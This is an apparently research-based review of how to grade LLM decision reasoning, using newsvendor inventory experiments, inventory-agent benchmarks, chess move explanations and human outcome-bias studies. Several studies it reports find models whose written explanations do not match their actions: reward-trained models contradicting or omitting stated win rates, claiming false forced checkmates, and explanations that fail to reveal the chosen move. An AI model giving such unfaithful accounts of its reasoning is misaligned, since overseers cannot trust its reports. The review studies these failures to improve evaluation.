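Schweitzer and Cachon asked MBA students to make 15 decisions at each cost. Before ordering, the students could see the whole distribution of profit for any quantity. The 33 students with usable data ordered an average of 176.68 units when the best order was 225, and 134.06 when it was 75. Both averages are too close to 150, a pattern that later researchers called the pull-to-center effect.

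Feedback didn't help, since the average order hardly changed over the rounds. Studying the problem in a course didn't help either. In a second experiment with the same range of demand, the orders of 44 students who had done so averaged 186.88 and 142.17. A later replication, which the University of Texas at Dallas lists under the same title, fully reproduced the pattern. But Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* describes newer research in which experience minimized the effect.

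Risk aversion can't explain the pattern by itself, because it would lower both orders. Schweitzer and Cachon suggest that people may start from average demand and adjust too little, or that they may dislike ordering an amount far from actual demand. Neither tendency reduces profit much at high margins. Schweitzer and Cachon calculate that students' average orders lost 5% of attainable profit at a cost of 3 and 61% at a cost of 9. The profits they report are only two-thirds of what a price of 12 implies, but the percentages are about right.

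### How language models order

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave the same problem to three older models. Each model played 15 rounds per condition, received its results after each round and wrote an explanation for every order. The team repeated each condition with ten different demand sequences. The table adds the regret of each average order, calculated from the formula above.

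| Decision maker | Average order at cost 3 (best 225) | Regret | Average order at cost 9 (best 75) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182.42 | 36 | 175.25 | 201 |
| GPT-4o | 176.03 | 48 | 168.89 | 176 |
| LLaMA-8B | 147.72 | 119 | 158.45 | 139 |
| Students (Schweitzer and Cachon) | 176.68 | 47 | 134.06 | 70 |

These regrets are minimums, because high and low orders cancel out when averaged but their costs don't. For example, if orders had a standard deviation of 50 units, the average regret would be 50 francs higher.

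At a cost of 9, all three models ordered more than the average demand of 150, so they weren't just adjusting too little from that average. GPT-4 ordered almost the same amount at both costs, and its average order at a cost of 9 would lose 88 francs per round. That order was 70% further from the best one than the students' was, but its regret was nearly three times as large.

The choice of scale also changes which model looks best. Averaged over the two costs, regret is 112 francs for GPT-4o, 119 for GPT-4 and 129 for LLaMA-8B. As an average share of attainable profit, regret is 81% for GPT-4o, 91% for GPT-4 and 68% for LLaMA-8B, so LLaMA-8B moves from last place to first.

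The models' explanations often sounded sensible. Liu and colleagues found that "balance" was a dominant word in them, although the prompt had asked the models to weigh overordering against underordering. In one round, GPT-4o ordered 230 units when the best order was 75, to "balance profit maximization with inventory risk minimization". That order loses 368 francs on average. The explanation mentions both risks, so it could pass a criterion that requires only that. A more useful criterion would require comparing the 3 francs lost on a missed sale with the 9 lost on an unsold unit. A grader can check for this comparison without calculating the best order.

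Liu and colleagues also report that GPT-4o came within about 0.1% of the best order when they moved demand to between 901 and 1,200. They attribute this accuracy to the model's efficient architecture, but that experiment also gave the models the formula for the best order, which is a simpler explanation. LLaMA-8B had the formula too, and at a cost of 3 its average order was 123 units too low. Its error was 11%, compared with 34% in the first experiment, because the best order was now larger, at 1,125 units. Its regret still rose from 119 to 304 francs, so percentage error in the order is a poor substitute for regret.

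*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models over 20 newsvendor rounds and measured how far their orders were pulled from the best quantity toward average demand. A score of 0 means ordering the best quantity, and 1 means ordering average demand. For a high-margin product, GPT-4o scored 1 and 0.925 under two wordings of the task, GPT-4.1 scored 0.405, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no pull toward the average. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, so it ordered less than average demand when it should have ordered more.

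Asking Qwen2.5-72B to reflect before ordering reduced its score from 0.70 to 0.255 under one wording of the prompt. With uniform demand, regret is proportional to the square of this score, so moving halfway from the average to the best order removes three-quarters of the loss from always ordering the average. The model's lower score would cut its loss from 49% to about 7% of that amount.

*AIM-Bench* also includes repeated ordering, where it compares each order with the one that would have been best for the demand that followed. Zhao and colleagues consider this distance more informative than results such as stockout rates. But measuring against the best order in hindsight can favor the bias they want to detect. In the newsvendor problem at a cost of 3, the root-mean-square distance from actual demand is 87 units for an order of 150, the average demand, and 115 for the best order of 225.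 An agent that always ordered the average would look better, even though it would earn 112.5 francs less per round.

### Repeated orders

When unsold stock carries over, an order also affects later weeks. A base-stock policy deals with this by adding up the stock on hand and on its way, then ordering enough to bring the total up to a fixed target. For roughly normal demand, a common target is

$$S = \mu L + z\sigma\sqrt{L}$$

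where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of weekly demand, $L$ is the number of weeks the stock must cover, and $z$ is the number of standard deviations that matches the critical ratio. In *STOCKTAKE*, a missed sale costs \$20 and holding a unit for a week costs \$1. The ratio is 20/21, which makes $z$ about 1.67. Demand averages 20 units with a standard deviation of 4, and the stock must cover four weeks, so the target is about 93 units.

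A base-stock policy is optimal under the standard assumptions that ordering has no fixed charge, costs are proportional to quantities, demand follows the same distribution every week, and customers wait for items that are out of stock. With a fixed charge, it is better to wait until stock falls to a lower threshold and then order up to the target. If customers leave instead of waiting and deliveries take time, a base-stock policy is generally no longer optimal. *SabreAgent* (2026) cites research showing that a base-stock policy still approaches optimality in some limiting cases, and that ordering the same amount every period approaches optimality when deliveries take very long.

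These assumptions matter because a standard policy can be a bad reference. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, built 1,320 problems with changing demand, delayed deliveries and lost sales. Their conventional program estimated demand from past data and applied a base-stock rule with a cap on each order. It earned a normalized reward of 0.445, compared with 0.494 for Gemini 3 Flash alone and 0.538 for the same model when it was given the program's recommendation and could override it. A grader that penalized every departure from the program would have marked down many good decisions.

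The model was better at detecting changes in demand and orders that never arrived, while the program was better at tracking long delivery pipelines. The results also suggest that the models responded too little to the relative costs of overstocking and understocking, as in the newsvendor experiments.

Baek and colleagues also had 69 people play three of the problems. People who saw the combined system's recommendation and reasoning earned 0.534, compared with 0.482 for that system alone and 0.466 for people who saw only the conventional program's recommendation. The comparison doesn't show how much the written reasoning contributed, because the people who saw it also received a better recommendation.

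When no formula gives the value of an order, researchers can estimate it by simulation. The program places the order, draws a possible future, follows a fixed policy for the remaining weeks and records the total cost. The average cost over many futures is the estimate, and repeating this for every candidate order shows which is cheapest. This method estimates an order's value under the fixed policy, which equals the value defined earlier only if that policy is optimal.

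Testing candidate orders on the same simulated demands removes most of the random noise from the comparison. For example, the newsvendor orders of 225 and 200 differ in expected value by 12.5 francs. If each order is tested on separate random demands, it takes about 35,000 draws per order for a 95% interval around that difference to exclude zero. If both are tested on the same demands, about 430 draws are enough.

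### Naming the problem and paying too much for it

*STOCKTAKE* comes closest to testing a grader of inventory reasoning. In its simulation, an electronics importer faces 26 weeks of hidden problems with demand, suppliers, freight prices, ports, product quality and a shipping canal. Each week, the agent reads indirect signs of these problems, orders stock and writes down its reasons. Shipping takes three weeks by sea at \$4 per unit, or one week by air at \$15.

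A grader, GPT-5-mini, reads the reasons and lists which of the six kinds of problem they identify, without seeing which ones are real. A second grader agreed with it on 89% of sampled weeks for the labels that matter. Costs come from the simulator, and the benchmark converts them into a skill score:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{base}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{base}} - C_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{base}}$ is the cost of the base-stock policy, which ignores all the signs, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the average cost of a reference policy. Before every order, the reference policy calculates the probability of each problem and simulates about 200 futures. It has the same weekly data as the agent, plus the exact probabilities that govern the simulator.

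| Model | Problems named | Average delay in weeks | Average skill | Runs cheaper than base-stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models named most of the problems quickly, but two of them spent more on average than a policy that ignored the problems. A score based only on whether the agent identified the relevant problem would be nearly the same for all four. Rank correlation would hide how close these scores are. The exact shares of problems named have a Spearman correlation of 0.8 with skill, because the small differences happen to fall in nearly the right order. Four randomly ordered agents would do at least as well 17% of the time.

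The models made opposite kinds of mistakes. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a blocked port but counted 104 units in transit as stock it could rely on and ordered nothing more. It was out of stock for the last four weeks. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognized a two-week canal closure but locked its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air shipments and ordered 80 more units, although it already had 117 on the way and demand was about 20 a week. A useful reasoning criterion would have to include whether the response is proportionate to the problem.

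Stockout rates alone would have been misleading. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of stock in 34% of the problem weeks when it had correctly named a problem and in 19% of those when it had not. The other three models showed the same pattern. *STOCKTAKE* attributes this to severity, since the worst problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause stockouts.

The skill score also has a scaling problem, because it divides an agent's saving over the base-stock policy by the cost gap between that policy and the reference. On one set of events, the base-stock policy cost \$9,101, the reference \$6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 \$8,539, giving a skill of 0.26. The same saving of \$562 would score 1.12 if the gap were only \$500. This helps explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a lower average skill than Grok 4.5 but a higher median, 0.15 against −0.08. The reference is also not a true optimum, and agents beat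 it in 33 of 196 runs, partly through luck.

*STOCKTAKE* includes 200 runs containing 5,200 weekly orders with written reasons, but it doesn't compare grades with the expected cost of individual orders. Researchers could make that comparison by scoring the reasons with a full decision-quality rubric and estimating the cost of each order by simulation.

### A grader for operations research exams

*Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (Kumar, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model's grades with human grades on similar material. The researchers had o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight problems from past doctoral qualifying exams at Columbia Business School, including variants of the newsvendor problem, and graded the 24 answers by hand. GPT-4o also graded each answer three times, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the correct solution in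 its prompt.

GPT-4o's scores and the human graders' scores had a correlation of 0.77 and differed by an average of 3.82 points. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the grader is reliable in this setting. But the average human scores were 94.5 for o1, 95.75 for o3-mini and 84.63 for Claude. Much of the agreement therefore comes from differences between the models. Giving every answer its model's average human score, without reading it, would produce a correlation of 0.66 and an average error of 4.11 points. Among o3-mini's answers alone, the correlation was about −0.1.

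GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders looks better within problems, but most of it could come from ranking Claude last. The human graders gave different scores to 18 pairs of answers to the same problem. GPT-4o put 15 of these pairs in the same order, tied two and reversed one. Claude wrote one of the answers in 15 of the 18 pairs. GPT-4o ordered 14 of those correctly, and always ranking Claude last would also have got 14 right. The other three pairs are too few to show whether GPT-4o can rank answers by the two stronger models.

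The same study asked models to write programs for six simulated decision problems, where the results did not depend on a grader. Claude had the lowest exam scores of the three models but performed best overall on these problems, with nearly optimal solutions to five of the six. o1 sometimes produced no numerical answer, and in an inventory problem with two suppliers it mishandled deliveries and unfilled orders. These results are an imperfect check on the exam grades, because programming a simulation takes different skills from writing out a proof and the models' programs were not always comparable. GPT-4o failed to produce a reasonable solution to the newsvendor problem, so its agreement with human graders on the exams may have depended heavily on the solutions in its prompt.

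## Chess: engine evaluations as a near-exact reference

In chess, both players see the whole board and the result depends only on their moves. So a chess test can show whether a grader recognizes sound reasoning and a sensible choice of alternatives, but not how it treats a good decision that turns out badly through luck. Engine evaluations are also a less exact reference than the expected values in the newsvendor problem.

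### From centipawns to win probability

A chess engine is a program that searches possible continuations, scores the positions it reaches and works backwards to a score for each available move. It reports scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means an advantage worth about one pawn. It also reports the principal variation, the line of play it rates best for both sides. Stockfish, a free engine that plays far better than any human, is the usual reference.

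Centipawns are a poor unit for regret because losing a pawn matters much more in a level game than in one that is already won. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, therefore use a formula from the chess site Lichess, which converts a score of $c$ centipawns into a win percentage:

$$W(c) = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

A level position gives a win percentage of 50%, a lead of eight pawns 95.0% and a lead of nine 96.5%. Giving up a pawn lowers the win percentage by about 9 points in a level position, but by only 1.5 points when the player is nine pawns ahead. The regret of a move is the win percentage after the best move minus the win percentage after the chosen one.

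Hebbar and colleagues sort moves by this loss, counting a loss of up to 10 points as a good move and more than 30 as a blunder. By that standard, giving away a pawn in a level position still counts as a good move. Researchers testing a grader should keep the numerical loss, because sorting moves into these categories removes many of the differences the grader is supposed to rank.

The win percentage only approximates a move's exact value. With perfect play from both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so all the moves that preserve a draw have the same value and no regret. The win percentage still ranks these moves differently because it estimates the chances of players who make mistakes. Engines also stop searching long before most games would end, so a deeper search can change the scores.

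In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) consider engine scores reliable enough to treat as an oracle when the engine has enough time to search. That is reasonable for judging a move that gives away a rook, but not for ranking two moves whose win percentages differ by half a percentage point. In endgames with seven or fewer pieces, researchers can look up the exact result in tablebases, which are complete databases of such positions.

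### Checking each claim in the reasoning

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used engine data to check a model's reasoning as well as its moves. They fine-tuned two open 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 analyses a program had generated from engine data. Each analysis covers three moves and states, in a fixed format, what each move captures, whether it gives check, how play might continue and the resulting win rate. The fixed format allows another program to extract and check these claims without a grader.

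They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. In the outcome-only version, the outcome is the chosen move, not the result of a game. A separate neural network estimates the chance of winning after the move, and the model receives that estimate as its reward. Their own method, verifiable process supervision, adds rewards for the claims:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{move}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

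Here $r_k$ is the score for one kind of claim, $w_k$ is its weight, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reasoning counts. A stated win rate gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's and no credit if it is more than 10 points away. An error of 5 points gets about half credit. The weights shift during training towards the kinds of claims the model still gets wrong.

Three of the study's measures correspond to links in the decision quality chain:

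- For alternatives, candidate coverage is the share of the engine's top moves that the model considers.
- For information, win-rate error is the average gap between the model's stated win rates and the engine's, with 1 meaning 100 percentage points.
- For reasoning, consistency is the share of positions where the model settles on the candidate to which it gave the highest win rate.

There is no measure for the frame because the prompt already tells the model what to decide.

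| Model and training | Best move found | Candidate coverage | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.212 | 0.207 | 0.310 | 0.961 |
| Then outcome-only reward | 0.534 | 0.302 | 0.452 | 0.721 |
| Or outcome and process rewards | 0.536 | 0.441 | 0.218 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuned | 0.215 | 0.226 | 0.346 | 0.978 |
| Then outcome-only reward | 0.541 | 0.385 | 0.732 | 0.312 |
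| Or outcome and process rewards | 0.545 | 0.508 | 0.286 | 0.985 |

### Better moves with worse reasoning

Outcome-only training more than doubled the share of positions where each model found the best move, but win-rate error rose and consistency fell. This is the reverse of the result in the poker study by Dai and colleagues, where reasoning scores rose without a matching improvement in play.

A rubric could therefore rank these models in the wrong order. If win-rate accuracy is 1 minus the error and the three criteria count equally, Qwen3-8B scores 0.62 after fine-tuning and 0.52 after outcome-only training, even though the outcome-only version finds the best move far more often. The weakest-link rule gives 0.21 and 0.30, which is the right order, and does the same for the Llama model. This may be a coincidence, since the three measures aren't on a common scale.

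Some of the decline in reasoning comes from missing claims rather than false ones. Kim and colleagues count a missing win rate as an error of 100 points (1.0). If Qwen3-8B left out the win rate for a fifth of its moves and was as accurate as before on the rest, its average error would rise from 0.310 to 0.452. The smaller Qwen3-4B had an error of 1.0 and a consistency of 0 after outcome-only training, so it had almost certainly stopped stating win rates.

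Kim and colleagues conclude from the Llama model's consistency of 0.312 that nearly 70% of its moves contradicted its own analysis. But some of those analyses may have contained no win rates to contradict. A rubric should score missing claims and false claims separately, because a model that leaves out claims isn't necessarily choosing moves less carefully.

However, other measures show real errors. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in describing captures fell from 0.399 to 0.215. Sample analyses from models with outcome-only training contained false claims of a forced checkmate in ten moves. The reward depended only on the move, so it did not penalize these claims.

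Qwen3-8B considered fewer different moves, 1.65 on average instead of 2.20, but chose them better, so candidate coverage rose. Candidate coverage is hard to interpret on these puzzles because in their positions every move but the best one is much worse. A grader that rewarded the model for also discussing the second- and third-best moves might be rewarding it for considering two bad moves.

Adding process rewards improved all three measures but hardly changed how often the models found the best move. Qwen3-8B's estimated Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, was 1706 with process rewards and 1670 without them. With a gap that small, the higher-rated version has an expected score of only about 55% against the other. The three measures are close to what the process rewards encouraged, so their improvement mainly shows that the training worked as intended.

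Process rewards made the choice of move depend more on the written analysis. When Kim and colleagues edited the analysis to give a different candidate move the highest stated win rate, the final move changed in 93.6% of positions for the model with process rewards and 41.5% for the model without them. A grade for the analysis is therefore better evidence about the decision in the first model.

### Three graders at equal accuracy

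Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash grade the reasoning from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. They compared models that found the best move about equally often, so better play could not explain a difference in average scores. A Qwen3-8B model trained with process rewards averaged 3.42, and one trained only on outcomes averaged 2.58. The corresponding Llama models averaged 3.27 and 2.27.

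The graders' prompt included a summary of the engine's analysis that listed the engine's top five moves and described how the analyzed move compared with the best one. But the instructions for relevance and completeness told the graders not to check the accuracy of numerical evaluations. The instructions for clarity favored specific evidence, such as win rates and named continuations, whether or not it was correct.

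These criteria suit the fixed format that the models with process rewards had learned. The outcome-only models in this comparison had not been fine-tuned first and wrote free-form text. For Qwen3-8B, the largest gap was in clarity, 3.75 against 2.43, and the smallest was in relevance, 2.86 against 2.50. Grading the fine-tuned model with outcome-only training would have been more informative, because it had learned the same format but made more errors within it.

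The graders' validation has a similar limitation. One person scored 50 analyses, and the rank correlations between those scores and Claude Opus 4.6's ranged from 0.69 for completeness to 0.89 for relevance. But the sample was chosen to cover the full range of automated scores, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The correlations don't show how well the grader ranks several analyses of the same position.

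Kim and colleagues also tried using a grader for process rewards by training Qwen3-8B on GPT-4o-mini's scores for the same four criteria. Two other graders rated the resulting reasoning no better than that of a model trained only on outcomes. GPT-4o gave the grader-trained model an overall average of 2.25, compared with 2.71 for the outcome-trained model, and Gemini 3 Flash gave them 2.65 and 2.71. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini rewarded text that sounded like someone thinking aloud.

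In an outcome-only run with Qwen3-4B, longer analyses were less likely to arrive at the best move (correlation −0.44). Harder positions may have caused both the longer analyses and the mistakes, so the correlation doesn't show that writing more made the model play worse.

### Reasoning scores before and after training

In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on several kinds of chess data before reinforcement learning. One kind trained the model to give the best move immediately, and another trained it to give the best line of play over the next four to six moves, counting both sides. A grader, gpt-oss-120b, scored the reasoning from 1 to 10 for efficacy, efficiency and faithfulness. Faithfulness means that the chosen move follows from the written reasoning.

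To check the grader, two authors scored 96 and 73 samples without knowing which model had written them. The grader's combined scores correlated with theirs at 0.57 and 0.39. For efficacy, the criterion closest to sound reasoning, the correlations were only 0.41 and 0.24. All four correlations are statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variance. The samples also came from many different models, so some of the agreement may reflect differences between models.

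The researchers left factual accuracy out of the grader's instructions to assess the reasoning by itself. They measured accuracy separately by extracting the moves mentioned in each text and using a chess program to check whether they were legal. The table shows why the two scores need to be read together. Move rank runs from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best and excludes illegal answers.

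| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Legal answers | Move rank | Mentioned moves that were legal | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8% | 0.56 | 12% | 6.3 |
| Mainly best-move data | 55% | 0.62 | 48% | 5.0 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 98% | 0.82 | 83% | 2.2 |
| Mainly best-line data | 52% | 0.60 | 48% | 4.9 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 93% | 0.75 | 88% | 5.1 |

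The untrained model had the highest reasoning score in the table, although 92% of its answers were illegal. A decision can't be good if it rests on illegal moves, so a decision-quality rubric can't leave out accuracy as the reasoning score does.

The best-move version improved its play while its reasoning score fell by more than half. In one example, it discussed its king and rooks and then moved a pawn it had not mentioned. The grader gave this 1 out of 10 for faithfulness, which seems right even if the pawn move was good. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to choose good moves without learning to explain them, and that training with whole lines of play helped keep its explanations connected to its moves.

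They also found that the reasoning score before reinforcement learning was a statistically significant predictor of performance afterwards. The correlation, roughly estimated from their tables, is about 0.7 across the 12 training runs if the study's four chess tasks count equally and illegal moves count as zero. It drops to 0.1 among the nine runs with the same amount of training data, but returns to 0.7 when the one run whose reinforcement learning covered a single task is excluded. The correlation is too unstable to support a forecast for a new model.

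After reinforcement learning that rewarded the models only for their answers, the reasoning score for their explanations has a correlation of only about 0.06 with how well they play, calculated in the same way. The earlier score may partly measure general ability, which helps a model learn.

### False claims that a grader misses

Hebbar and colleagues tested graders on commentary that explains a given move. They compared their own system, ACT-Eval, with GCC-Eval, an existing grader whose criteria Kim and colleagues had adapted. GCC-Eval receives engine analysis and reference commentary in its prompt but has no tools for checking individual claims. It gave one commentary 4.9 out of 5, although two of the commentary's three main factual claims were false and the commentary missed every key idea an expert had identified.

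ACT-Eval splits commentary into small factual claims and has GPT-5.4 check them with tools. One example is a comment that moving the queen to e4 centralizes it, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares an advance along the e-file. The tools confirm that the queen is in the center, but show that it doesn't attack b4 and that a pawn blocks the file. ACT-Eval rejects a claim if any part of it is false.

In 264 of 500 commentaries, ACT-Eval marked at least half of the factual statements as false. GCC-Eval gave 39.8% of these 264 a relevance score of at least 4 and 25.0% a completeness score of at least 4, so it often overlooked serious errors. How well its scores distinguish good commentary from bad also depends on how often it gave such scores to the other 236.

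ACT-Eval's rejections are much more reliable than its acceptances. Four strong amateur players checked 50 claims and agreed with 83% to 94% of its rejections, depending on the player, but with only 14% to 57% of its acceptances. On average, they agreed with 74.5% of its verdicts. Since ACT-Eval had rejected 70% of the sampled claims, a checker that rejected every claim would have agreed with the players about as often.

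Hebbar and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 check 29 clearly false claims with and without tools. It caught 23 (79%) with tools and 15 (52%) without them, so their statement that the tools account for most of its ability to detect errors is too strong. The comparison also favors the tools, because the claims came from a sample of which ACT-Eval had rejected 70%.

The tools made a larger difference when models had to judge the move. Without them, GPT-5.4 criticized 39 of 265 moves, but only five of those were among the 41 the engine rated as mistakes or blunders. Choosing 39 moves at random would have found about six. With tools, it criticized all 41 bad moves and only two others. GPT-5.4 was writing commentary on the moves rather than grading them, but a grader would need the same knowledge to score a move.

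A commentary can be factually correct and judge a move correctly, yet omit the reason for the move. Hebbar and colleagues describe a queen check that forces the opposing king to a particular square, after which a rook sacrifice wins the opponent's queen. One commentary rightly called the check the strongest move and made defensible claims about the attack, but never mentioned the sacrifice. Because the move has zero regret and the claims pass fact-checking, a grader has to know the main idea to notice the omission. Giving GPT-5.4 tools reduced its rate of false statements from 22.0% to 9.2%, but its coverage of experts' main ideas stayed at about 44%.

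### Stronger players with weaker explanations

Bhaskar and colleagues trained a small model called QUEEN by connecting a language model to a chess network and repeatedly training it on its own analysis of later positions. They estimated its rating at 2697, far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 2071. They then used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade explanations from 1 to 5. Structural coherence measures whether an explanation covers reasonable alternatives and important continuations. Conceptual coherence measures whether it uses chess ideas correctly and avoids invented ones.

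| Model | Estimated rating | Structural coherence | Conceptual coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | 514 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

The rank correlation with playing strength is 0.82 for structural coherence, 0.3 for conceptual coherence and −0.1 for fluency. C1-4B, for example, lost all 32 of its games but received 4.94 for fluency. With only five models, the correlations are suggestive at best, but they fit the idea that considering the right alternatives is more closely related to good play than using the right concepts is.

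GPT-5.6 Sol may have favored its own explanations, which received the highest score for conceptual coherence. But QUEEN's low score could be accurate. Bhaskar and colleagues think QUEEN's training can pass on invented tactical ideas from one round to the next, even while its moves improve.

### What happens when researchers hide the move

Chess also offers evidence on the control that hides the chosen action from the grader. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, removed the moves from explanations of 200 endgame puzzles and asked GPT-4.1-mini, which had written the explanations, and other models to guess the intended move. GPT-4.1-mini recovered its own move 38% to 40% of the time, depending on the style of explanation. It recovered the correct move only 6% to 9% of the time, mainly because it had rarely chosen that move.

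Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B recovered the intended move in fewer than 10% of cases. On a smaller set of 50 puzzles, Llama's rate was 4.7% from the board alone, 7.3% with the masked explanation, and 68.0% when the explanation still named the move. Hiding the move may be a better control in chess than in the poker example, where the stated odds reveal the choice. But GPT-4.1-mini's higher rate suggests that the grader should not be the model that wrote the explanation, since that model may choose the same move without using the explanation.

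Explanations can also change how a model ranks moves. Parfenova gave Qwen2.5-32B explanations from unrelated puzzles. With brief explanations, the model ranked the correct move in its top three in 26% of puzzles, down from 42% with no explanation. This supports asking a grader for its own solution in a separate session, before it reads any response.

Familiar chess terms did not reliably indicate a good move. In rook endings, explanations that used the expected vocabulary made the model's move easier to recover, but the move was correct 9.2% of the time, compared with 14.3% when the explanation lacked those terms.

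None of these studies set out to compare a rubric grader's scores with the win probability lost by each move it graded. A direct comparison would need an engine search deep enough to give stable evaluations. The grader could use tools that report facts about the board, such as which squares a piece attacks, but not the engine's evaluations. Researchers could then repeat the test with the grader given those evaluations to see how much of the agreement depends on them.

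The positions should include some where several moves are almost equally good. Bhaskar and colleagues assembled 1,000 positions, each with at least five moves whose win rates were within 3% of the best. In such positions, large differences in scores should come from the explanations.

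## Whether the grade changes when only the luck changes

In poker, bandit and inventory problems, unlike in chess, chance events come between a decision and its result. Researchers can therefore change only the luck by keeping one response fixed, including its action, its reasons and the information the agent had, and having the simulator draw the outcome again. The grader scores the response once with a good outcome attached and once with a bad one, in separate sessions so that it can't compare the two.

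Outcome sensitivity is the mean score after a good outcome minus the mean score after a bad one:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(S_i^{\text{good}} - S_i^{\text{bad}}\right)$$

Here $S_i^{\text{good}}$ and $S_i^{\text{bad}}$ are the scores of response $i$ with the good and bad outcomes. The action, the reasons and the information are the same in both versions, so the quality of the decision is the same. For example, a poker call worth 10 chips on average is as good in the 70% of hands that it loses as in the 30% that it wins. If the grader already has every relevant fact, the outcome adds no information about that quality, and $\Delta$ should be zero.

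Outcome sensitivity can reverse the ranking of two decisions. In the newsvendor problem with a unit cost of 3 francs, the best order, 225, loses money when demand is below 56.25, which happens on about 19% of days. An order of 150 loses money on only 12.5% of days but earns 112.5 francs less on average. Suppose a grader would give the order of 225 a score of 8 and the order of 150 a score of 7.5, but deducts 2 points after a losing day. If demand is drawn separately for each order, the worse order gets the higher score in about 16% of comparisons. If both orders face the same demand, this happens in about 6%. Averaging over many days doesn't remove the bias, because the better order loses money more often. The gap between the average scores is about 0.38 instead of 0.5.

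A grader that gives every response the same score also has an outcome sensitivity of zero, so researchers need to report within-problem agreement alongside outcome sensitivity. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes the reverse test, which checks whether graders notice faults in an agent's work when the final reply stays the same. It warns that without paired versions, a grader can get credit for detecting faults it missed.

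### Outcome bias in human raters

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ran five studies in which undergraduates read about other people's medical decisions or monetary gambles and how they turned out. The students rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision maker, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They gave higher ratings after good outcomes, although they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had.

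*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes one of the medical cases. A 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but some patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Participants rated the decision from −3 (very bad) to 3 (excellent). The average rating was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. In a later wave of the survey, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

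The two versions also give different risks of death, 8% and 2%. The dataset's listing suggests that the risk was 8% in the version that ended in success and 2% in the one that ended in death. If so, people gave the lower rating to the decision with the better odds, and the rating gap would probably be larger if the decisions were identical.

Baron and Hershey's first experiment had only 20 participants, each of whom rated decisions with both kinds of outcome. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, ran a preregistered replication with 692 people. They showed different outcomes to different people, which makes it harder for participants to notice what is being tested. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, records the replication as a success, with an effect in the same direction as the original.

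Professional assessors show the bias as well. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored diagnostic decisions in six case descriptions. Each description had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. Scores averaged 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, where 5 or less means insufficient. Most of the supervisors' written feedback discussed the trainee's process. A grader's explanation that discusses only the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the outcome didn't affect the score.

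Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable after learning it. Baron and Hershey thought hindsight bias might partly explain outcome bias, but Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, report independent effects. A grader might likewise estimate the original odds correctly and still lower the score after a loss, so accurate probability estimates don't rule out outcome bias.

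### When an outcome is legitimate evidence

Judging by results can be reasonable when the rater knows less than the decision maker did. Suppose a rater doesn't know whether the bypass operation had a 2% or an 8% risk of death and considers the two equally likely. If the patient dies, the chance that it was the riskier operation becomes

$$\frac{0.08}{0.08 + 0.02} = 80\%$$

If the patient survives, the chance is 0.92/(0.92 + 0.98), or about 48%. A death should therefore lower the rater's opinion of the decision considerably, while survival should hardly raise it. Once the rater knows the risk, the outcome shouldn't affect that opinion. Baron and Hershey's students had the decision maker's information, so this argument doesn't explain their ratings.

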